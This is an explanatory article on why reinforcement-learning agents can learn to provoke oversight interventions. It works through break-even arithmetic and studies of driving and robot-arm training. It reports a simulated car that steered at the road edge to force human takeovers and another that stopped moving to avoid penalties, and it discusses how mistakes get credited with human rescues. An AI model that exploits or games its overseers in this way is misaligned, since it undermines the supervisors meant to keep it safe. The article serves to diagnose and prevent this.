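# Agents that learn to provoke oversight interventions because intervention pays off

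## What an intervention is worth to a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Trial and error can cause damage, so developers often have a person or an automatic safeguard monitor the agent and stop, reset, override or help it when needed. Each of these acts is an intervention. Developers intend interventions as corrections or precautions, but in the training data they are also events that follow the agent's actions, and training strengthens actions that lead to high reward.

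If an agent tends to do better after an intervention than it would have done by carrying on, training can teach it to bring interventions about. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) removed the part of their method that discouraged human takeovers, and their simulated car learned to drive straight at the road boundary, where the human had to take the wheel. Here, provocation means acting so as to make an intervention more likely because of what follows it. An agent can learn to do this just by coming to assign a higher value to an action, without any notion of a human or of rescue.

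### States, rewards and value estimates

At each step the agent observes a state, which is the part of its situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this is roughly its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The agent picks an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designer chose to reflect how well the task is going. Each such move is a transition, and a series of transitions from a starting state to an end is an episode.

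The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the extra delay reduces its value only slightly. In another interpretation, from *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the agent permanently enters a dead state with no further reward.

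The agent cannot observe its return in advance, so it learns to predict it, and these predictions are called value estimates. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state, and the value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking that action in that state. In many systems one neural network, the critic, produces the estimates, and a second network, the actor, learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, the actor can therefore learn to choose it.

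After each transition, the agent shifts its value estimate for the action it took toward the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it reached. This update is called a backup. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it for a given policy as the immediate reward plus the expected value at the next step. Over many transitions, backups spread the value of a success at the end of an episode to the actions that came before it, which can include actions that did not contribute to it.

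On-policy methods learn the value of the policy that is making the decisions, while off-policy methods learn the value of a different policy (*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, 2020). Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, updates its value estimates using the action the agent takes next. Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, uses the action it currently rates best in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Overrides complicate this distinction because the action carried out may not be the one the policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not by itself predict how it will respond to overrides.

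### Interventions as transitions

To the learner, each intervention is a transition to a next state that has some value, though interventions look very different to the people who carry them out.

- In a takeover, a human controls the system for some steps and then hands it back. The agent resumes from wherever the human has left it, usually nearer the goal.
- A reset returns the agent to a starting state. That is a loss to an agent close to success and a gain to one that is stuck.
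- A help request is an action by which the agent itself asks for advice, a takeover or a reset.
- A safety backup is an automatic controller that replaces the agent's action when it judges that action unsafe. Engineers also call it run time assurance or, in one common form, a safety filter. (It has nothing to do with the backup that updates a value estimate.)
- A shutdown ends the run, so no reward follows it.

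An intervention such as shutdown can have positive or negative value for an agent. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing it when the agent expects a positive return from continuing, and by causing it when the expected return is negative. For example, an agent that faces only penalties does better if it is shut down.

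What an agent learns from an override also depends on how the system records it. Langlois and Everitt discuss how a designer can sometimes choose whether to treat the override as part of the environment's response or as a change to the agent's action. If the system logs the action the agent proposed, that action gets credit for whatever followed, including any rescue by the supervisor. If it logs the action that was carried out, the supervisor's action gets the credit, but earlier actions that led to the override can still be reinforced, depending on the learning rule.

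### The break-even condition

Suppose that in state s the agent has an action that triggers an intervention, after which it finds itself in state s′. Let c be the intervention cost, a penalty charged to the agent when its action triggers an intervention. If the step brings no other reward, provocation pays when

γV(s′) − c > Q(s, a*)

where a* is the best action available that does not trigger the intervention. V(s′) covers everything that happens afterwards. If the designers let the agent keep rewards that the human earned, it includes the human's own work.

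In an example with invented numbers, an agent working alone succeeds 60% of the time and earns a reward of 1 for success, so carrying on is worth 0.60. A human who takes over one step later succeeds 98% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, provoking the takeover is worth 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. The agent therefore gains by provoking it unless the penalty for doing so exceeds about 0.37. If the agent's own success rate rises to 90%, that threshold falls to about 0.07.

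The same arithmetic shows how slow or inattentive a supervisor can be before a free intervention stops being worth provoking. The last row of the table assumes that the agent fails the task if it tries to provoke an intervention and nobody responds.

| Illustrative example | Agent succeeds 60% alone | Agent succeeds 90% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even intervention cost | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Longest wait for the human at which provoking still pays | 48 steps | 8 steps |
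| Lowest chance of a response at which provoking still pays | 62% | 93% |

The incentive to provoke an intervention is therefore strongest early in training, when the agent performs worst and its supervisor is probably most alert. A fixed penalty of 0.10 would not deter this agent until it could succeed unaided 87% of the time. But an agent that provokes a takeover at every opportunity gets little practice at the rest of the task, so it may never reach 87%.

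Designers commonly subtract a weighted penalty from the reward whenever a safety filter corrects an action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that if the filter also stays on during training, an optimal policy will never propose an action that needs correcting, because the correction would incur the penalty without benefiting the agent. It adds that in practice the penalty's weight changes how the resulting controller behaves, and that nothing guarantees that the policy will always propose safe actions.

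The example assumes that the agent makes an honest attempt alone, with no rescue if it goes wrong. If the human would also rescue a failed honest attempt, trying first would be worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.97, or about 0.99, slightly more than provoking. So in this simple case, provoking is the better choice only if the supervisor reacts to some visible error but cannot repair an honest failure, perhaps because the failure comes too late or is too hard to notice.

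Nearly the same inequality appears when designers want the agent to hand over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can pass a question to a stronger one partway through its answer. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is lower than the stronger model's chance minus the cost of the handover, measured relative to the cost of a wrong answer. If the stronger model succeeds 98% of the time and the relative cost is 0.37, the threshold is 0.61, as in the example above without the discount. Seeking an intervention because its expected benefit exceeds its cost is therefore not in itself a malfunction. Shaikh's model has an action that only hands over, whereas a car that needs a human to take the wheel has to do something alarming first.

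### Provocation, dependence, mistaken credit and avoidance

An agent may draw many interventions, or fail without them, because of faults other than having learned to provoke them, and those faults need different fixes.

The natural first check for provocation is the intervention rate over the course of training. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as intervention steps divided by all the steps the robot takes. It should fall as the agent improves. In the robot-arm system of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), operators correct often at first and less as the policy succeeds more. A rate that stays high or climbs is a warning sign, but a hard task or a nervous supervisor would produce one too. The agent's behaviour just before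 each intervention is stronger evidence, especially if it makes an error there that it avoids when nobody is watching. The most direct test, which follows from the definition of provocation, is to penalise the agent for interventions or remove their benefit, retrain it, and see whether the triggering behaviour goes away.

An agent is dependent if it performs well only while the intervention mechanism is switched on, whether or not it seeks interventions. The test is to run the trained agent with the mechanism on and then with it off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this for safety backups in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, counting an agent as dependent if its return and success rate dropped significantly with the backup off. An agent that provokes interventions will often fail this test too, so the test by itself does not show whether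 an agent is provoking interventions or only dependent on them.

An agent can come to depend on interventions without being attracted to them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots behind a filter that corrected any action about to cause a collision. Many different proposals then led to the same corrected action and next state. In terms of the break-even condition, an unsafe proposal was worth as much as the safe action that replaced it, and interventions carried no penalty, so the agent had no reason to seek or avoid them. The filter also kept near-collisions out of the training data. A standard actor-critic method trained this way collided in 98% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. Their own method learns only from the actions carried out and imitates the filter's corrections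 in artificial near-collision states. With local sensing and no filter, it had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes.

An agent's dependence on an oversight mechanism does harm only if someone removes the mechanism after training or it breaks. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a suitable filter can in the long run do as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, as long as the filter stays in place. For this reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, and its agents learn strategies that avoid needless overrides.

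Mistaken credit is an error in the agent's value estimates. When a robot arm fumbles a part and a person takes over and finishes the job, backups carry the reward for success through the person's steps to the fumble. Liu and colleagues describe how this inflates the critic's estimates for the actions that forced the human to step in, and how the actor then drifts toward repeating them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note the same hazard in *ReF-HIL*. Using the invented numbers again, suppose the fumble leaves the arm in a position from which it would succeed only 20% of the time unaided. The fumble is then worth about 0.20, but the estimate from episodes in which a human stepped in is 0.97. The higher figure is a fair forecast while a human is present, but not for a robot that will work alone. If the actor acts on that figure, it can learn to provoke interventions, but if some other action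 has a still higher estimate, the error may never affect its behaviour.

One can find mistaken credit by comparing the critic's estimates for the actions just before interventions with how well the agent does from those points on its own. Luo and colleagues use up to ten of the robot's own actions immediately before each intervention. The human data in *Q-OIL* (2026) suggest that using only the last action would be a mistake, because the value of the agent's action at that moment was nearly the same whether or not the human stepped in, and takeovers tended to follow a period in which progress had stalled or reversed.

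An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give up on its task to avoid intervention. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander whose supervisor steps in when it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground altogether. The paper explains that if a supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids intervention. If the supervisor objects only to a single bad action in a single state, many policies avoid intervention, and most of them may fail at the task. Agents could similarly learn never to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which concerns whether language-model agents know when to ask, includes a gate in its training reward to prevent this.

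An intervention rate near zero is therefore a good sign only if the success rate has held up. A high intervention penalty can also lower the intervention rate by making the agent stop attempting the task. In the variant of the example where the human rescues honest failures, each attempt has a 40% chance of incurring the penalty c, so trying is worth about 0.99 − 0.40c. Once c exceeds roughly 2.5, the agent does better by never trying. At a 90% success rate the limit is close to 10, so a penalty that wouldn't deter a skilled agent can stop a beginner from attempting the task.

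## Driving agents that head for the road edge so a human takes over

In a study of Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a method from Li and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive toward the road boundary so that a human would take over. HACO trains the car while a person sits at a steering wheel ready to override it, and penalizes the car for takeovers. When the researchers replaced this penalty with a flat one, they had the opposite problem, and the car learned to stay where it started.

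### Learning to drive from takeovers alone

The car learns in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own road layouts. Li and colleagues used 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, with other vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles as obstacles. At each step the car receives its speed, heading and distance from the road edges, directions to the destination, and 240 distance readings of its surroundings. It then sets a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. When the human sees danger coming, they press a paddle beside the wheel and take over the steering and pedals.

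HACO gives the car no reward during training, not even for making progress or avoiding collisions. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to write a reward that covers overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers. The car has to learn what the human wants based on when they take over and what they do next. The simulator does have a reward for progress, speed and arrival, but the researchers used it only to score the trained car and to train competing methods.

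Training HACO took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The trained car then reached its destination without a human driver in 83% of test episodes. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, reached 82% when trained on the simulator's reward with a penalty for collisions, but its training took a million steps and involved about 2,770 safety violations, compared with 30 for HACO.

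In training, the car and the human together follow a mixed policy:

πₘ(a|s) = πₙ(a|s)(1 − I(s, a)) + πₕ(a|s)G(s)

Here πₙ is the car's policy and πₕ is the human's. I(s, a) is 1 if the human would override action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. G(s) is the probability that the car proposes an action in state s that the human would override. If the human would override 30% of the car's proposals in some state, the car carries out the human's action 30% of the time in that state.

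HACO's critic estimates what Li and colleagues call a proxy value, a stand-in for the missing reward. It learns by minimising the average of

(y − Q(s, â))² + I(s, aₙ)(Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ))

where aₙ is the action the car proposed, aₕ is the human's action, and â is whichever of them the simulator carried out. The part that begins with I applies only when the human overrides the car. It lowers the estimate for the car's proposal and raises the estimate for the human's action.

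The squared part is an ordinary backup with the reward left out. It moves the estimate for the action carried out toward

y = γE[Q(s′, a′) − α log πₙ(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action the car's own policy would choose in the next state s′. The logarithm gives the car a bonus for varied behaviour, so that it keeps exploring, and α sets the size of the bonus.

### Why a takeover can look valuable

Li and colleagues say the danger arises because the proxy value describes the mixed policy. It estimates how well things go from a given state with a human ready to step in, but the car will later drive without one. A state at the road edge can therefore have a high value when a competent human is driving.

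HACO lowers the value estimate for any action the human overrides, but only in the state where the override happened. This does not make it immune, because a car usually needs several steps to reach the edge and the human does not override the early ones. The estimates for those steps come from backups alone, so they can still rise because of the rescue that follows.

The lack of a reward probably makes this worse. Apart from the exploration bonus, only the human's corrections create high estimates. Clean driving is worth only the discounted value of the states it leads to.

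Suppose, in an invented example, that the critic assigns a value of 1 to the human's correction at the road edge, and that the car's policy there now favours a similar action. With HACO's discount factor of 0.99, steering toward an edge five steps away has a value of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. Keeping to the lane until a takeover 50 steps later has a value of about 0.61. Heading for the edge gets the higher value, even though the critic has correctly lowered the value of the action that the human overrode.

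This reading of the equations doesn't explain why HACO's car without the takeover penalty failed to turn back from the edge by itself in testing. A car that had fully learned the human's correction would have done so. The critic's high estimates may have spread to nearby states and actions before the policy learned to make the correction. Li and colleagues mapped the proxy value only for the full method, so their maps can't show whether this happened.

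Methods that only copy the human should not have this problem, because they have no estimate of future value that a takeover could raise. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, which succeeded in 4% and 64% of test episodes. HACO's value estimates therefore made it a better driver than these methods, but also created the risk that it would provoke takeovers.

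Safety figures from training may not reveal that a car provokes takeovers. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk of failure during training. The limit depends on how often the human acts unsafely, how often they fail to step in, and how many different actions they tolerate. It applies to the car and the human together, so a car that steered for the road edge at every opportunity could stay within the limit throughout training and then crash as soon as it drove alone.

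### How HACO charges for takeovers

When the human takes over, HACO charges the car according to how far its proposed action differed from the human's:

C(s, aₙ) = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖aₕ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors of steering and throttle. The penalty is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. For example, it is 2 if the car steers right and accelerates while the human steers left and brakes equally hard. The penalty doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it is 0 when the car brakes gently and the human brakes hard, provided their steering differs by the same proportion.

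Li and colleagues penalize the car only at the first step of a takeover, because they reason that the action it proposed at that moment is the one that violated the human's intentions. A long takeover therefore brings no larger penalty than a short one.

A second critic, the intervention value function, learns to predict the total of future charges:

Qᵢₙₜ(s, a) = C(s, a) + γE[Qᵢₙₜ(s′, a′)]

This has the form of an ordinary value estimate, with penalties in place of rewards. Its backups carry the expected penalty to the earlier actions that led toward the edge, just as the value of the human's correction is carried back to them. Lowering the value of the overridden action in the state where it was taken does not directly penalize those earlier actions.

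The car's policy then learns to choose actions that maximise

Q(s, aₙ) − α log πₙ(aₙ|s) − Qᵢₙₜ(s, aₙ)

so that Qᵢₙₜ plays the part of the intervention cost in the break-even condition. With all of this in place, the share of steps driven by the human fell over the course of training, and the car's proposals came to resemble the human's.

### Removing the charge, and making it flat

To test the effect of penalizing interventions, Li and colleagues removed Qᵢₙₜ and trained the car again. It drove directly toward the road boundary. In testing, it never reached a destination and its average return was 84.77. The full method had a success rate of 0.83 and an average return of 349.25. They conclude that the car had learned to "abuse" the human, whose constant takeovers raised its proxy values.

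This comes close to the direct test for provocation from the previous section, because the car headed for the road edge when trained without the intervention penalty and drove normally when trained with it. The car's course toward the edge is stronger evidence of provocation than its test success rate of zero, which poor driving alone would also produce.

The researchers also tried keeping the penalty but fixing it at 1 for every takeover. The success rate was again 0.00, with a return of 23.23, and they report that the car learned to stay at its starting point. That return suggests the car moved a little in some scenes, because in the test a car that never arrives is rewarded only for progress and speed.

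Li and colleagues attribute the problem to human reaction time. Training ran at about ten steps a second, so a driver who reacts half a second late intervenes about five steps after the mistake. By then the car may already be steering back to safety. A constant penalty applies in full to that good action, so the car has trouble learning which of its actions was at fault. It can reliably avoid the penalty only by staying out of any situation that might worry the human, much as the simulated lander in the previous section stayed away from the ground.

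The cosine penalty handles late reactions better because it is almost zero when the car is already doing roughly what the human would do. In principle, a car could exploit this by drifting toward the edge and turning back just as the human grabs the wheel, which would avoid most of the penalty. The full method's falling takeover rate suggests that the car did not do this often.

Late reactions became a problem when a human replaced a program as the supervisor. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), HACO's predecessor from the same group, used an already trained driving program as the guardian and left human feedback to future work. Such a program can judge each action before the car carries it out, and it takes over when its own probability of choosing that action falls below a threshold. The earlier method also relied on a reward function, which HACO dropped.

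In a third ablation, the human stepped in less often and drove for longer each time, and the success rate fell to 0.397. Fewer takeovers mean fewer penalties, which might have weakened the deterrent, but they also give the car fewer examples of where its mistakes begin. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

One person took part in each experiment, and the researchers repeated the full method three times but ran the ablations only once because human time was scarce. A single run cannot show how often a car trained without the penalty for takeovers would head for the boundary, or whether a driver with different habits would have taught it something else. Cars trained with the full method also drove slowly and yielded often, which Li and colleagues attribute to human drivers braking when they rescue a car.

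### Evidence from later driving systems

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) built on HACO in the same simulator. It kept the cosine penalty at the first step of a takeover and added a penalty for actions that disturb the traffic behind the car. Without the takeover penalty, the car also tended to drive straight at the boundary, and it succeeded in 2% of test episodes. When the traffic penalty was removed instead, the car succeeded in 85%, so the failure came from removing the takeover penalty.

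In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) combined human takeovers with standard models of how vehicles follow one another and change lanes. During a takeover, their system compares the human's action with the one the traffic models produce and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value. They too penalize the car only at the first step of a takeover.

All three teams ran similar ablations. The table gives the success rate in testing, with the return in brackets.

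| Version of the method | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Huang, Sheng and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 (349.25) | 0.85 (354.34) | 0.85 (391.48) |
| No takeover charge | 0.00 (84.77) | 0.02 (82.0) | 0.32 (156.78) |
| Charge without cosine similarity | 0.00 (23.23) | 0.02 (25.0) | 0.46 (172.15) |
| Less frequent takeovers | 0.397 (220.03) | 0.397 (219.0) | 0.58 (248.36) |

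It is uncertain how much independent weight HAIM-DRL's apparent replication of the HACO results deserves. All three ablated versions of HAIM-DRL scored almost exactly the same as HACO's, including an identical 0.397 when takeovers were less frequent. Both teams ran these tests once, with a live human driver, so one would expect the scores to differ more.

In the work with traffic models, the car trained without a penalty for takeovers did much worse than the full method but still completed about a third of its trips. Huang, Sheng and Chen suggest that it became overly dependent on human feedback. They warn that a car could cross the road boundary to draw takeovers, but they do not report that this one did. The result is therefore better evidence of dependence than of provocation. It also shows that removing the penalty does not always reduce success to zero, although the systems differ in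 too many ways to explain why.

The same team trained cars with HACO's full method again, using experienced and novice human supervisors. Supervisors with at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator drove for 31% of the training steps, and their cars succeeded in 82% of tests, close to the original figure. Those with less than an hour of practice drove for 48% of the steps, and their cars succeeded in 75%. Training with novices also produced over four times as many safety violations. These runs support HACO's main result and show how much the intervention rate can depend on the supervisor, but they all kept the penalty for takeovers, so they don't show what happens without it.

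Huang, Sheng and Chen also derive a limit on how far the states a car meets in training can differ from those it would meet alone:

‖dₘ − dₙ‖₁ ≤ (βγ / (1 − γ)) · E‖πₕ(·|s) − πₙ(·|s)‖₁

Here dₘ is the distribution of states under the mixed policy, and dₙ is the distribution when the car drives by itself. The double bars denote the distance between two distributions, which is at most 2. β is the intervention rate, weighted toward states where the car and the human disagree most. A car that keeps provoking takeovers keeps β high, so the inequality gives little assurance that it will drive alone as it did in training. Even a low intervention rate may not help much, because with a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, and the inequality constrains the distance only if β times the average disagreement is below about 0.02.

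### Penalties at the start of a takeover

A penalty for the start of a takeover can also be a fixed amount within an ordinary reward function. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained cars to turn left across traffic and to steer through a highway jam. They gave the cars a reward of 10 for finishing, a penalty of 10 for a collision, and a separate penalty of 10 at the first step of any takeover. They did not penalize later steps, reasoning that the human is driving by then and the car's actions no longer cause the resulting states. Researchers have also used such penalties for robot arms. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that gives a negative reward when an intervention starts.

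A rough estimate of how strong this deterrent is can ignore discounting and the smaller rewards for speed and smooth steering. If the human always finishes the job, provoking a takeover yields a reward of −10 + 10 = 0. If the car succeeds alone with probability p, and nobody steps in when it fails, trying to drive without provoking a takeover yields an average of 10p − 10(1 − p). This is positive only when p exceeds one half, so a car that fails more often than it succeeds could still gain from provoking takeovers.

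HACO penalizes the action the car proposed, whereas Wu and colleagues store their penalty with the action carried out, which at that step is the human's. This lowers the critic's estimate for the human's correction, and backups then lower its estimates for the car's earlier actions that made the correction necessary. The car still learns to make the correction because, at steps where the human drives, its policy is trained by imitation rather than from the critic.

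Wu and colleagues argue that their penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. They assign each state a number called a potential, equal to the penalty divided by γ if the human would find the state unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The added reward is γ times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. Adjustments of this form are known to preserve the best policy. The proof assumes that the human always judges a given state the same way, which Wu and colleagues concede is hard to maintain in practice because people tire and differ from one another.

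The argument has another gap. A true adjustment of this form would also give the car an offsetting reward when it left an unacceptable state, and the takeover penalty never does. That is an advantage for deterring provocation, because a penalty guaranteed to preserve the best policy could not discourage provoking takeovers if that were the car's best policy.

Wu and colleagues did not test whether the penalty prevents provocation. They compared learning speed and driving performance, and in the training comparisons they replaced the live human with a model that imitated one. In their ablation, the penalty helped the cars learn, but the method of choosing which human examples to replay mattered more for final performance.

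Another way to remove the incentive is to schedule interventions regardless of how the car drives. In *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025), experts corrected a simulated car's steering at regular intervals, for a fixed number of steps each time and up to a total limit. The car therefore cannot provoke a correction by driving badly. But a person who steps in only on schedule cannot rescue the car from danger at other times, which is a large part of why HACO has a human at the wheel. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), which concerns real-world driving, credits HACO with reducing the burden of constant supervision but still treats balancing human guidance, safety and efficient learning as a critical challenge.

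## Robot arms whose mistakes are credited with a human rescue

HACO's car received no reward in training, but robot arms that learn with human help usually get one for completing the task. When a person rescues the robot and the task succeeds, the robot's earlier mistakes can be credited with that reward. Several methods from 2026 are meant to prevent this. In their experiments, the problem mostly appears as inflated value estimates and poor policies. None of their papers reports a robot arm that sought rescue, as HACO's car did when it was trained without a takeover penalty.

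### Human corrections in HIL-SERL

Many of these methods build on or are compared with HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. HIL-SERL trains a real robot arm from camera images. An operator first steers the arm through the task 20 to 30 times with a 3D mouse, and collects examples of success and failure to train a program that recognises a finished task. The robot then practises on its own, and gets a reward only when the program detects success. The operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from.

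The system keeps two stores of past transitions, one for demonstrations and one for practice. Steps under human control go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice store. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so human corrections make up a larger share of the training data than of the steps taken. The system does not mark the robot's steps just before a takeover as mistakes.

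After training, the robots succeeded in 100% of test trials on every task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained only to imitate a similar amount of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

The HIL-SERL paper advises operators against repeated long interventions that end in success. It warns that these make the critic overestimate values, particularly early in training, and can make training unstable. It reports that the robot improves faster if the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore.

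The advice makes sense because after a short correction the robot still has to finish the task, so success depends partly on its own ability. If the operator always finishes, almost any mistake leads to success, and the robot can no longer learn from the outcome which actions were good. Early in training, when the robot rarely succeeds alone, most of the successes in its data would then be the operator's.

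### How a rescue raises the value of a mistake

In an invented example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step that completes the task earns a reward of 1. The robot makes a mistake that would lead to failure and a return of 0, but a person takes over and completes the task in three steps. The return from the mistake is therefore 0.9³, or about 0.73. A correct six-step route from the same state, without help, has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

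Going by these returns, the robot does better by making the mistake, because the human finishes the job faster than it can. This advantage would disappear if the rescue took five steps, and the correct route would be better if the rescue took longer.

HIL-SERL's backups use the action that the robot's policy would choose next, not the one the human took. In principle, this off-policy update should keep the human's rescue from raising the estimated value of the robot's mistake. But the same network estimates the value of both actions, so a high estimate for the human's action can also raise the estimate for the robot's.

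Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, have the opposite concern, that HIL-SERL's backups make too little use of the returns people achieve. They train their critic directly on recorded returns, so in the example it would learn a value of 0.73 for the mistake. Their robot compares its current action with a stored one and imitates whichever the critic rates higher. The robot could therefore abandon the correct action for the mistake, a weakness that Luo, Wang and colleagues point out in their work on ReF-HIL.

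Wang and Wang report 99% success after 30 minutes of training a real robot to pick up and insert a USB plug, whereas HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. If this result holds up, mistaken credit doesn't have to prevent a robot from learning a task. One possible reason is that a mistake plus a rescue often takes longer than doing the job properly, so discounting favours the correct route. But each of the six methods has the same success rate on the real robot as on a simulated peg-insertion task, which is surprising for separate experiments. Wang and Wang have also not yet reported the ablations that would isolate the effect of using recorded returns.

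### Penalising the start of an intervention

One way to stop a rescue from rewarding a mistake is to remove the task reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot a reward of −1 on the step just before a human intervenes and 0 on every other step. In the example, the mistake is then worth −1 and the correct route 0, however quickly the human finishes.

They reason that people can often detect a mistake more easily than they can correct it. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the braking shows that something went wrong earlier, even though it doesn't demonstrate good driving.

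In simulation, Luo, Dong and colleagues used a supervisor that usually stepped in when the robot's action was worse than its own by more than a set margin. On a hopping task where a good expert scores 100, a robot trained with RLIF scored 108, even though its supervisor scored only about 15. HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections, scored 25. When the supervisor intervened at random moments instead, the average score on a task of rotating a pen with a robotic hand fell from 78 to 35. With a person supervising a real arm, RLIF reached 100% success at a tight peg insertion in about 20 minutes, and 95% at unfolding a cloth.

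Luo, Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − Vᵣₑf, V* − Vₑₓₚ) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the value of the best policy, and V is the value of the learned policy. Vᵣₑf is the value of the policy the supervisor judges the robot against, and Vₑₓₚ is the value of the supervisor's own control. δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor steps in, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's two policies. The robot can therefore do better than the person correcting it if that person judges actions better than they control the robot. When γ is 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so the guarantee is much weaker if the supervisor tolerates large errors.

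RLIF removes the reward for being rescued, but it can still favour one long takeover over several short ones. It penalises only the start of an intervention, so a robot that would otherwise be corrected repeatedly does better if the human takes over once and stays in control. With a discount factor of 0.9, three short interventions that start four steps apart carry a total penalty of about 2.09, compared with 1 for a single takeover that lasts until the end. RLIF also gives the robot no incentive to finish the task unless the human intervenes when it is slow.

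Real supervisors may also intervene too late, so the penalty falls on the wrong action. *Q-OIL* had four people supervise training on two simulated tasks, and neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned within the budget of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other.

Another option is to keep the task reward and penalize takeovers. In the example, any penalty above about 0.14 on the mistake makes the correct route more valuable. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before each takeover and makes it smaller for earlier steps, because it is less certain that they helped cause the takeover. In the paper's ablation, the penalty made training substantially more efficient.

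Iavorskaia and colleagues penalize only the first few takeovers in each episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the task reward. Later takeovers carry no penalty, so the robot has less reason to avoid them.

The best time to apply the penalty is less obvious when the human needs time to adjust. *ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot whose operators control it with their own body movements. After taking over, they often hesitate or pull back the robot's hands while they adapt to its pose. The method therefore applies the same penalty as for a failed attempt at the point when the operator starts to make steady progress, so both the robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation count as leading to failure.

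On a whiteboard-wiping task, this version succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 50% when the penalty came at the start of the takeover. With 20 trials each, the difference is three successes, which is weak evidence that placing the penalty later works better.

### Correcting the values of earlier steps

Liu and colleagues correct the critic's training targets and leave the reward unchanged. Their method, PACT, first looks for the part of an episode where the robot went wrong. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete. PACT marks a segment as poor when this estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The segment ends when progress resumes for three steps in a row, or at the takeover if that doesn't happen.

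PACT then compares the critic's estimates for two actions in the state where the human took over:

A = max(Q(s, aᵣ) − Q(s, aₕ), 0)

Here aᵣ is the action the robot's policy would choose and aₕ is the human's. If the critic rates the robot's action higher, PACT treats this as an error and subtracts a weighted difference between the two ratings from the targets for the poor segment. The weight rises from about 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end. Separately, training moves the policy toward the human's action and away from the robot's.

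Even with this correction, the mistake can still get credit for the rescue. In the example, the human's first action has a return of 0.81. If the critic rates the robot's action below 0.81, A is 0 and the mistake keeps its value of 0.73. If the critic wrongly rates the robot's action at 0.95, PACT lowers the target for the mistake from about 0.86 to 0.72, still above the correct route's 0.59. The correction can be larger for a mistake that lasts several steps, because each target builds on the corrected estimate for the next step.

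The table shows success rates and critic errors for five tasks on a real arm. The error is the critic's estimate minus the recorded return, averaged over the poor segments of episodes that ended in success after a human intervened.

| Task | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with PACT | Critic error with HIL-SERL | Critic error with PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | +0.029 | −0.042 |
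| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | +0.114 | −0.061 |
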